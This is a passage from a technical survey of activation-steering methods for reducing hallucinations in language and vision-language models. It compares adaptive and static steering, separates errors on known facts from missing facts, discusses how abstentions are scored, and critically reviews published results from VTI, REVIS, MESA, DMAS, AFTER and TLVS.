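Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for all of these methods. A router whose weights must add up to one always applies some correction, even if none of its vectors fits. SADI scales the same components for every input, and TruthFlow's network turns any activation into a vector. TRACESTEER can lower its steering strength, but it does so based on uncertainty, not on how unfamiliar the input is. At a given step, it can therefore apply the same strength to a confidently wrong draft and a confidently right one.

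Weng and colleagues trained a version of TruthFlow to refuse harmful requests, then tested the steered models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 97% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 87% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. A method that steers every input can therefore severely impair a model on harmless tasks, though a vector for truthfulness may do less damage than one for refusal.

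FineSteer can leave an input alone. It finds the main directions $V$ in the activations of training questions that need steering, whose mean is $\mu$, and measures how much of a new activation lies along them:

$$s(h) = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}(h-\mu)\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}$$

If $h - \mu$ is (3, 4) and $V$ contains only the first direction, the score is 9/25, or 0.36. When the score is below a threshold, the steering quickly weakens towards zero. With refusal vectors, this gate kept Qwen's GSM8K accuracy at 95%, compared with 34% when FineSteer steered everything.

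Mathematics problems are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, but a gate for hallucination is harder to build because, as Cheng and colleagues found, little can be predicted from the question alone about whether the answer will be false. If the gate switches steering off because a question is unfamiliar, it avoids a wrong correction but leaves any hallucination in the original answer.

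## Correcting known facts and missing facts

A model may give a false answer even though it has stored the right one, or because it has not stored the right one at all. Steering can plausibly help in the first case, because it can change which stored information reaches the output. In the second case, steering cannot supply the missing fact at any strength or in any direction, and can at most make the model respond with "I don't know".

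### What a shared direction can carry

Suppose 100 obscure people come from 100 different towns, and a model has no information about any of them. A static vector might make "London" more likely for all 100, which would be right for at most one of them. To get every town right, the correction would have to change with each person to match their town.

An adaptive method can vary the correction, but it computes the variation from activations that do not contain the missing facts. TruthFlow and TRACESTEER are partial exceptions because they train extra parameters on correct answers and could memorise some of them. Those facts would then come from the new training data, and the methods still could not supply facts absent from it.

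Known facts are different because the activations already contain the answer. As a simplification, suppose that the logit of each candidate answer $i$ has two parts:

$$z_i = c_i + w\,r_i$$

Here $c_i$ reflects how common the answer is in similar text, $r_i$ is what the model recalls about the subject of the question, and $w$ is the weight on that recall. For the capital of Australia, let Sydney have $c = 2$ and $r = 0$, and Canberra $c = 1$ and $r = 2$. Sydney leads 2 to 1.5 at $w = 0.25$, but Canberra leads 3 to 2 at $w = 1$. A vector that raises $w$ could also turn "Istanbul" into "Ankara" for Turkey, although it contains neither name. But if the model recalls nothing about the subject, every $r_i$ is zero and raising $w$ has no effect.

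Real models do not separate the two parts so neatly, but Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a direction in Google's Gemma 2 models that acts somewhat like $w$ (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). When they added it at the last token of a name, later attention heads gave more weight to that name. The effect was strongest in the heads that carry facts about a person or film to the position where the answer begins.

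### Sorting errors by what the model knows

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering works better on known facts. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered more than 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and more than 20,000 from Natural Questions. They answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. A fact counted as known if all six answers matched the reference and as missing if none did. The study excluded the remaining 3% to 5% of questions.

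The researchers changed the prompt to produce errors on known facts, which led to errors on 4% to 14% of them. Llama, for example, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate." Other prompts imitated personas, contained typing errors or asked for help as an ordinary user might.

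Simhi and colleagues followed Inference-Time Intervention, adding five times the difference of means at 48 attention heads. They built one vector from errors on known facts and another from errors on missing facts, and tested each on its own kind of error. The ranges below cover three models and four kinds of prompt:

| | Known-fact errors repaired | Missing-fact errors repaired | Right answers spoiled by the known-fact vector |
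|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13–21% | 5–7% | 1–5% |
| Natural Questions | 7–23% | 2–7% | 1–7% |

Steering repaired a larger share of known-fact errors than of missing-fact errors in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Simhi and colleagues also report repairs of up to 33%, but that figure comes from a preliminary search for good settings on one model, one dataset and one split of the data, and it required steering feed-forward layers instead of attention heads. The percentages are consistent with 84 cases of each kind, in which the vector repaired 27 known-fact errors and 2 missing-fact errors and made 13 right answers wrong. The researchers chose attention heads for the main experiment because steering them did less damage.

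Steering repaired a few missing facts, but this does not show that it supplied new information. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in six attempts. A vector can also make the right type of answer more likely, as may have happened with MoSV, and some of the resulting guesses will be correct.

Steering repaired less than a quarter of the errors on known facts. This is a modest result, because the models had answered correctly six times out of six under the original prompt, so returning to that prompt should repair nearly all of the errors. Simhi and colleagues also report no comparison with a random direction, which matters because some of these errors may be so fragile that almost any disturbance would correct them.

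A static vector would do net harm on most of these known facts, because right answers are far more common than errors. When Llama is instructed to be truthful on Natural Questions, it gets about 119 of 1,000 known facts wrong. Steering corrects 22 of these errors but spoils 37 of the 881 right answers. The same calculation gives a net loss in 23 of the 24 combinations.

This is a good argument for adaptive steering, provided that the errors can be detected. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained on known-fact errors under one kind of prompt detected them almost as well under the others. The model's own confidence is a less reliable guide, because 9% to 43% of known-fact errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and confidence measure. A method that steers only uncertain answers would miss these errors.

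Correcting every error on facts the model knows would still leave most errors in place. On TriviaQA, with the same instructions to be truthful, Llama knew the answer but got it wrong on about 3.5% of all questions and didn't know the answer to about 31%, so only about one error in ten involved a known fact.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that steering along a direction that helps detect errors corrected none of them. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion), on 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they trained linear probes to predict wrong answers and computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. They steered along this difference at six strengths, from −3 to 3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right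 in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

The probes detected errors modestly well, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer predicted errors better. A probe has the advantage of working before the model writes the first token of the answer, but this early signal was clearly stronger than the later one in only two of the seven models.

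A probe can predict errors from a feature that correlates with them but does not cause them. For example, models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a probe could predict errors fairly well by detecting obscurity. Steering away from obscurity might make the model treat an obscure person as famous, but it would not add the person's birthplace to the model's knowledge.

Roy and colleagues caution that they steered at only one position and one layer, with a fixed strength. Inference-Time Intervention steers much more broadly. Roy and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show whether the direction was wrong or the intervention too crude. They also did not test an adaptive strength or separate known facts from missing ones. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so most of its errors probably concerned facts it had never learned, which no steering direction could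 have corrected.

A correction rate of exactly 0% is also suspicious, because Roy and colleagues report it even when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. Rerunning a model with sampling but no steering would normally correct a few wrong answers. They do not report how many answers changed, so the intervention could have had no effect or could have ruined the text. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a good probe gives a good steering vector, but it is weak evidence that steering cannot correct errors.

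### When the right answer is in the prompt

Steering achieved a much higher repair rate on a task where the prompt contains the information the model needs. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operate live websites. At every step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model had to choose one. Any action outside the list counted as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Overall, it hallucinated about a third of its 2,071 actions.

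A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues corrected them most effectively by training a probe at the point where the model starts to name a page element and adding a fixed multiple of its weights in layer 17. This static intervention fixed 85.4% of the hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all actions, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%.

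Several details weaken this result. The percentages correspond to only 41 hallucinated and 129 valid actions, and the result is the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. The result also depends heavily on strength, since at twice the best strength the same vector fixed nothing and broke 97% of the valid actions.

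The effect also depended on the prompt's format. When Aghzal and colleagues replaced the original JSON list with a numbered list, the same vector fixed 58.1% of the hallucinated actions and still broke 7.0% of the valid ones. Both prompts contained the valid actions, so missing information does not explain the loss. The researchers conclude that the vector partly encodes the format, so developers who change a prompt's layout may have to rebuild it.

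### Steering towards "I don't know"

A shared direction is better suited to abstaining than to supplying missing facts, because "I don't know" is an acceptable response to every question the model can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues found such a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

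Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $a_j(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Most $a_j$ are zero for any given activation. Steering with a feature means adding $\alpha d_j$ to the activation.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active for one group but not the other across all four types of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best feature for unknown entities responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the best feature for known entities responded to the real names.

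Ferrando and colleagues tested these features on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the small Gemma model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity feature made them slightly rarer, and in one example the model then invented facts about a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

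The known-entity feature can therefore cause hallucinations, even though it makes the model draw more on stored information about a name. In the formula above, raising $w$ helps only if the model retrieves something relevant. If it retrieves nothing but still has to answer, it outputs the most common answer.

Steering with the unknown-entity feature on every question would make the model much less useful, since it also led the model to refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The steering would have to be adaptive, with a detector that turns it on only when the model lacks the answer. The steering vector also had to be large, about twice the usual length of the activation.

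Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and topics suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked for Michael Jordan's sport, but responds with an apology when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

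Causing a refusal was harder. Weakening the "known answer" features for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified", but strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues needed very strong interventions and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from their successes, and their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

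A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and weakening them enough made the model decline to answer. A detector that flags unfamiliar names would probably miss such errors, because the person is well known and the model lacks only the requested fact.

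It is also unclear what steering adds once a detector has flagged an answer. A program could withhold the answer, or look up the missing fact and put it in the prompt. Roy and colleagues recommend pairing detection with such measures. Ferrando and colleagues did not compare steering with either alternative.

### How tests score an abstention

Many tests give no credit for abstaining. Suppose that a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that steering makes it withhold 250 wrong answers and 50 right ones:

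| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 550 |
| Wrong | 400 | 150 |
| Abstained | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Right minus wrong | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all that are not right | 100% | 33% |

Accuracy falls by five points, but the model makes fewer than half as many false statements. The last row uses AA-Omniscience's definition of hallucination rate. TruthfulQA's truthfulness score, unlike True\*Info, gives credit for abstentions, so it would rise from 60% to 85%.

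The repair rates in *HACK* and *Detection Without Correction* count only correct answers as repairs. A vector that turned every false answer into "I don't know" would score 0% on both, so these rates don't measure whether steering made the models abstain more often.

One alternative is to award one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when

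$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, as in a test that rewards only right answers, a model should always guess. With $\lambda = 1$, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with $\lambda = 3$, only when that chance is above 75%. In the example above, the withheld answers had a one-in-six chance of being right, so abstaining improves the score when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

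## Steering vision-language models

Object hallucination is more like the website task above than like a missing fact, because the image usually contains the information the model needs. Most steering methods for vision-language models are therefore designed to make the model rely more on the image and less on which words commonly occur together, such as "fork" and "plate". These methods can't correct an error if the vision encoder missed the relevant detail.

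Images also give researchers more ways to build contrastive pairs. They can keep the image and swap a true caption for a false one, keep the caption and blur or remove the image, or replace the image with an accurate description in words. Audio models allow a similar contrast. *Adaptive Vector Steering* (2025) subtracts the activations for a silent clip from those for the real one and adds the difference with more weight in later layers. This gave Gemma an F1 of 0.619 on questions about sounds, compared with 0.603 when all layers had equal weight.

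### Two static methods

Liu, Ye and Zou introduced Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI) in 2024, and later papers often use it as the static baseline. VTI steers both the image encoder and the language model, using vectors that stay the same for every input. For the image encoder, it averages the features of several altered copies of an image and subtracts the features of the original, which gives a direction towards more stable features. For the language model, it subtracts the activations for hallucinated captions from those for true captions of the same images, and adds the result at every layer.

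Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, steer in two opposite directions and compare the results. They had the model describe 1,000 photographs and labelled each sentence by whether it named an object missing from the photograph's annotations. The steering vector is the mean activation over tokens in correct sentences minus the mean over tokens in hallucinated ones. For each new token, the model runs once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and the method combines the two sets of logits:

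$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z^{+} - \alpha\,z^{-}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a napkin but no fork. The run steered towards correct text gives "napkin" a logit of 2.5 and "fork" 2, and the run steered the other way gives "napkin" 2 and "fork" 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined logits are 3 for "napkin" and 1 for "fork", so "napkin" is ahead by 2 instead of 0.5. With this method, even a weak steering vector can therefore change the output a lot.

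With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE rose from 85.1% to 88.0% on MSCOCO images and from 76.6% to 83.5% on GQA images. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 40.0%, and the captions still mentioned almost as many of the objects in the images. Steering in only one direction gained at most 1.8 points on MSCOCO and less on the other image sets, and at the highest strength it lost about 3.5 points on GQA. The MSCOCO result is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the strength combinations that Su and colleagues tried on the same benchmark.

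The following rates on GQA are estimates based on the accuracy and F1 scores. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for nearly half of the absent objects without steering and about a fifth with it. Qwen-VL-Chat recognised only about half of the objects that were present. Steering raised that share to about three quarters, but also raised the share of absent objects for which the model answered yes from about 1% to 7%. Steering therefore improved accuracy in both models but reduced object hallucination only in LLaVA-1.5.

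The two runs can share a batch, so the method takes only 12% to 19% longer than ordinary decoding on a GPU with spare capacity. Su and colleagues suggest that future methods could set the strength automatically from the input or the model's confidence.

### When the vector also carries language habits

A vector that reduces hallucination can damage other abilities. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *REVIS*. VTI lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 14% to 9% when captions were limited to 64 tokens, but raised it from 31% to 35% when the limit was 512 tokens. VTI also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of varied open-ended questions about images, from 70.2 to 56.4.

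Wu and colleagues blame entanglement, meaning that the vector mixes the intended change with others. They demonstrate this with a raw visual vector, which is the mean activation for true captions with the image minus the mean for the same captions without it. This vector should make the model rely more on the image, but in deep layers it points in much the same direction as a "language prior" vector, which represents guessing without evidence. They compute the language prior vector without an image, by subtracting the activations for refusals from those for hallucinated captions.

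Adding more of the raw vector therefore also strengthens the tendency to guess. Performance fell quickly above a strength of 0.5. Near 0.7, the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing, which reduced its hallucination score to zero.

Their solution is to remove the shared component by orthogonal projection:

$$v_{\perp} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}}\cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{prior}}$$

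Suppose the raw vector is (3, 4) and the language prior is (0, 2). Their dot product is 8 and the squared length of the prior is 4, so the formula subtracts 8/4 times the prior, or (0, 4), and leaves (3, 0). Steering along this vector no longer moves the activation towards guessing. A refusal also differs from a hallucinated caption in style and subject, so the projection may remove more than the tendency to guess.

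REVIS adds the projected vector in a single layer, and only at tokens whose activations have an unusually low cosine similarity with it. The method is therefore adaptive, and Wu and colleagues also tested it without this gate. The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object:

| | No steering | Every token steered | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% | 25% | 25% |
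| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 34% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54% | Model collapsed | 30% |

The projected vector worked just as well without the gate on Qwen2.5-VL, but the gate was essential on LLaVA-1.5 to prevent the collapse. A weaker static vector might also have prevented it. With the gate, Qwen2.5-VL scored 72.2 on MM-Vet, slightly above the unsteered model, and generated text at the same speed.

The reduction in hallucination on Qwen2.5-VL may be small. The percentages of captions are all whole numbers, as they would be if the test used 100 captions. If it did, the improvement is six captions. The share of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned did not fall on Qwen2.5-VL (8.1% before steering and 8.2% after), and on LLaVA-1.5 it fell only from 15.8% to 14.2%. The results would look like this if the steered captions simply mentioned fewer objects.

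REVIS also gained some of its accuracy on POPE by saying "yes" more often. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so the share of those that the model affirms is

$$1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

On the adversarial split, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 87.8% with steering, and its recall rose from 79.9% to 86.4%. These figures imply that the steered model recognised more of the objects present but also hallucinated nearly twice as often, affirming 10.8% of absent objects, up from 5.7%.

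### Shorter captions and cleaner vectors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* that VTI also has the side effect of shortening captions. They gave the steered and unsteered models the same captions word by word and measured how far the logit for ending the text was below that of the best alternative. VTI narrowed this gap throughout the caption, so the model stopped earlier. Since hallucinations become more common late in long captions, stopping early lowers the hallucination score without correcting any errors.

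Their method, MESA, produces a static vector that is meant to leave length and style alone. A small network learns to alter the image tokens so that the model favours the words it would favour if the image were blurred, scrambled or missing. A second training objective keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values. The steering vector is the main direction of difference between the activations for the original and altered tokens. They tested it on 1,000 images with LLaVA-1.5:

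| | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

Recall here is the share of the images' objects that the captions mention. MESA roughly doubled VTI's reduction in hallucinated captions while shortening captions much less. Much of VTI's weakness therefore comes from how it builds its vector. But cleaner vectors did not help on POPE's adversarial split with MSCOCO images, where MESA scored 83.2% and VTI 83.4%.

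Why MESA works is less clear. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only to imitate the effects of a degraded image, 46.4% of captions contained a hallucinated object. The share was lower, at 41.6%, when they trained it only to preserve the original probabilities, even though that objective does not concern hallucination.

### One vector from one image

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) train a static vector on a single image. Their method, OSGA, samples several captions for each candidate image and chooses the image whose captions vary most in hallucination score. It then takes a good and a bad caption that the model wrote for that image and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make the good one more likely and the bad one less likely. For every later input, OSGA adds this same vector to the image tokens at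 one layer.

The training also pulls the vector towards a "generative anchor". A text-to-image model generates a picture from the vision-language model's caption, and the anchor is the original image's features minus a multiple of the generated picture's features. If the caption mentions a nonexistent fork, the generated picture will probably contain one, so the anchor should point away from forks.

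Shi and colleagues also used anchors without the training step, which allows a comparison between adaptive and static vectors on LLaVA-1.5:

| | Captions with a hallucinated object | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.0% | 81.0% |
| One random image's anchor, used for all images | 51.4% | 80.1% |
| A new anchor for each image | 47.8% | 80.1% |
| One trained vector, used for all images | 28.8% | 77.3% |

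Adapting the vector to each image without training improved results by 3.6 points. Training a static vector improved them far more, so how the vector was built mattered more than whether it adapted to the input. Training a separate vector for each image might work even better, but would be very slow.

The choice of training image mainly affects recall. Vectors trained on ten randomly chosen images left hallucinated objects in 24.6% of captions on average, but recall fell to 67.4%. Strong steering reduced hallucination when applied in layers 1 to 5 and increased it in layers 10 to 22. Shi and colleagues call the procedure self-supervised, but it selects the training image by its CHAIR score, which requires a list of the objects actually present.

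### Retrieving a vector by the question

Yin and colleagues argue that a fixed vector is not enough because the right correction varies with the meaning of the question. Their method, Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering (DMAS), combines a truthfulness vector chosen for each question with a general perception vector:

1. They sort questions from two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, into four clusters by meaning.
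2. For each cluster, they run the model on images and questions followed by the right answer and then by a wrong one, and average the difference in each attention head's output at the last token. This gives the cluster's truthfulness vector, which they filter with principal component analysis to reduce noise.
3. For the perception vector, an object detector lists what is in an image. They subtract the activations for a noisy version of the image with a list of absent objects from those for the clean image with the correct list.
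4. For a new question, they compare its sentence embedding (a vector that represents the meaning of a text) with the average embedding of each cluster, and retrieve the truthfulness vector of the closest one.

They then steer each head $h$ with

$$a_h' = a_h + \alpha\,M^{f}_h D^{f}_h + \beta\,M^{v}_h D^{v}_h$$

where $D^f$ is the retrieved truthfulness vector, $D^v$ is the perception vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. The masks $M$ are 1 for the $K$ heads with the largest differences and 0 for the others. Each vector has its own mask because the two kinds of difference appear in largely separate heads. In LLaVA-1.5, right and wrong answers differed most in layer 30, while clean and noisy images differed most in layer 31. The perception vector is not purely visual, however, since the two inputs behind it also contain different text.

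The four clusters form separate groups in a two-dimensional plot, but as explained above, this doesn't show that they need separate corrections.

Retrieval in DMAS depends only on the text of the question. If a user asks "What colour is the car?" about two photographs, DMAS applies the same correction to both, even if the model would be right about one and wrong about the other. CHAIR captioning tests usually use the same prompt for every image, which makes DMAS a static method. DMAS lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 30.8% on CHAIR, but retrieval probably did not contribute to this reduction.

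On the four hallucination categories of MME, Yin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 improved from 565.33 to 659.99, out of a possible 800. But DMAS used greedy decoding, and with greedy decoding the unsteered model scored 604.99:

| | Reported baseline | Greedy baseline | DMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 175.67 | 190.00 | 195.00 |
| Count | 124.67 | 153.33 | 158.33 |
| Position | 114.00 | 113.33 | 133.33 |
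| Colour | 151.00 | 148.33 | 173.33 |
| Total | 565.33 | 604.99 | 659.99 |

The gain from steering is therefore 55 points, not 94.66, and almost all of it is in position and colour. As few as 11 of the 240 questions could account for it. With nucleus (top-p) sampling, the gain was only 17 points. Shi and colleagues' static vector raised the same model's score by 56 points, from 643.3 to 699.5. The totals can't be compared directly because the baselines differ, but these results don't suggest that retrieval is necessary for a gain of this size.

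On POPE, DMAS does about as well as ICT, which uses fixed vectors derived from noisy images and blurred objects. With LLaVA-1.5 and MSCOCO images, ICT is slightly ahead in accuracy (87.35% against 86.81%) and F1 (87.12 against 86.79). On GQA images, both have an accuracy of 85.27%, and DMAS has a marginally higher F1. With Qwen-VL, DMAS is more accurate than ICT by 0.1 points on MSCOCO and 1.1 on GQA.

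The gain over no steering on MSCOCO may also be smaller than it looks. Yin and colleagues report 81.4% accuracy for unsteered LLaVA-1.5. Su and colleagues measured 81.5% for the same model with sampling, but 85.1% with greedy decoding.

The formula for absent objects gives mixed results. On the adversarial split with MSCOCO images, DMAS raised the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 affirmed from 14.8% to 18.5%, so the accuracy gain came from recognising more of the objects that were present. With GQA images, the share fell from 29.0% to 22.7% and recall rose, so the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones.

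Yin and colleagues tested retrieval directly by merging the truthfulness vectors into one fixed vector. On MME, the fixed vector gave smaller gains than retrieval for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and on Qwen-VL's position questions it did worse than no steering. This is the best evidence for DMAS's adaptive part. But MME's categories have distinctive wording, so retrieval may help by recognising the type of question.

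A second test supports this reading. Yin and colleagues rebuilt the truthfulness vectors from POPE, which only asks whether objects are present:

| LLaVA-1.5 | No steering | Vectors from POPE | Vectors from AMBER and SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (greedy) | 605.0 | 630.0 | 660.0 |
| MMVP (visual details) | 30.3 | 52.3 | 54.3 |
| AMBER questions, F1 | 71.2 | 86.0 | 87.2 |

Vectors from one type of question produced over 90% of the gain on MMVP and AMBER but less than half of the gain on MME, where the whole loss was in position and colour. Varied vectors therefore seem to matter mainly for questions about attributes and relations. DMAS normally takes some of its vectors from AMBER before being tested on it, and the test makes that less of a concern.

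The truthfulness and perception vectors have overlapping effects. On POPE's adversarial GQA questions, accuracy was 75.1% without steering, 81.7% with the truthfulness vector alone, 81.4% with the perception vector alone and 81.7% with both. Combining them helped more in captioning, where the share of captions with a hallucinated object was 34.2% with the truthfulness vector alone, 42.4% with the perception vector alone and 30.8% with both.

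DMAS adapts only the choice of truthfulness vector. Yin and colleagues set both steering strengths and the number of attention heads by grid search over 726 combinations (11 values for each strength and 6 for the number of heads). They may have used different settings for different POPE splits. All three splits ask about the same present objects, so recall should barely vary between them, but with MSCOCO images it was 90.0% on the random split and about 85% on the other two.

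The method adds little time per token and also helps on tests that differ from its source data. On ViQuAE, which tests factual knowledge about what an image shows, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.0%. Gains on newer models were smaller. Qwen2.5-VL's MME score rose from 698 to 718, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.4% to 43.2%.

### An offset for each question and image

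*AFTER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the image affect the correction as well. On a set of POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 was 79.2% accurate when it saw the image and 93.4% accurate when it instead read an accurate description based on human annotations. *AFTER* therefore steers the activations for images towards those for descriptions.

For 500 annotated photographs, they turn the annotations into facts about objects, colours, shapes, counts and positions, and have another model write these up as a description. The general steering vector $\bar d$ is the mean activation with the description minus the mean activation with the image. A one-layer network $G$ then predicts how the correction for the current input should differ from the general one:

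$$z' = z + \alpha\,\big(\bar d + G(z)\big)$$

Because $z$ is a head's output for the current image and question, the offset can change with both. If the general vector is (2, 1) and the network predicts an offset of (−1, 1), the correction points in the direction (1, 2).

Removing the network leaves a static method, which Wang and colleagues tested on three models. "Hal" is the share of AMBER captions with a hallucination:

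| | No steering | General vector | With offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy | 80.1% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| InstructBLIP, POPE accuracy | 80.3% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| Shikra, POPE accuracy | 78.9% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Hal | 31.6% | 22.3% | 20.5% |
| InstructBLIP, Hal | 35.4% | 28.6% | 25.1% |
| Shikra, Hal | 49.5% | 38.2% | 33.2% |

The offset helped in all six cases, so adapting the direction seems to help. The static vector alone still accounted for 61% to 84% of each gain. Captions covered about as many objects as before, so the gains did not come from leaving objects out.

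Supervised training may explain part of the offset's success. Wang and colleagues trained the network with a different target depending on whether the object in the question was present. If the question asked about a fork that wasn't in the image, the target came from the sentence "There is no fork in the image." The network could therefore learn to detect from the activations whether an object is present and push the answer accordingly. Training a probe on the same labels and using it to answer POPE's questions directly would show how much of the gain comes from detection.

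AFTER needs annotated images, but it generated 29.7 tokens per second, making it the fastest of the inference-time methods that Wang and colleagues compared. Vectors learned from MSCOCO images also worked on GQA images, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.6%.

### Steering the words that depend on the image

DMAS and AFTER vary the direction of the correction, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, keep the direction fixed and vary the correction's strength from token to token. They compared the probabilities that models gave to each token of the same answers with and without the image, and found that removing the image hardly changed the probability of most tokens. In "There is a fork beside the plate", the image matters a lot for "fork" and very little for "is" or "the". A static vector steers all of these words equally, which can damage those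 that need no correction.

Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS) builds its vector from the same comparison. It subtracts the mean activation of the tokens least affected by the image from the mean activation of those most affected, then takes the main direction of these differences across examples. Gradient descent then refines the vector on answers in which people corrected the hallucinations.

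During generation, the model runs with and without the image at every step. TLVS measures how far the two sets of next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ diverge:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose only "fork" and "spoon" are possible. If the model gives them 90% and 10% with the image but 50% each without it, the divergence is 0.37. If it gives them 52% and 48% with the image, the divergence is only 0.0008. TLVS converts this number into a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets the strength to

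$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\min} + (\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})\,g_t$$

The method then smooths the steering strength over successive tokens and caps it according to the model's confidence. Some contrastive decoding methods also run the model without the image, but they subtract the resulting logits instead of using them to set a steering strength.

Divergence measures how much the image affects a word, not whether the word is wrong. If a model writes "fork" from language priors alone, it may do so with or without the image, and the gate would stay almost closed even though the word needs correcting. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is not usual. On average, hallucinated objects received stronger steering than correctly named ones, and both received more than other words.

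They also tested the vector at a fixed strength, before and after refinement. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that the AMBER captions mention:

| | POPE accuracy | AMBER captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5** | | | |
| No steering | 85.1% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| Fixed strength, initial vector | 86.8% | 35.9% | 45.4% |
| Fixed strength, refined vector | 88.7% | 28.1% | 44.5% |
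| Adaptive strength, refined vector | 89.8% | 19.7% | 51.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | | | |
| No steering | 86.9% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Fixed strength, initial vector | 86.8% | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Fixed strength, refined vector | 87.0% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Adaptive strength, refined vector | 87.3% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

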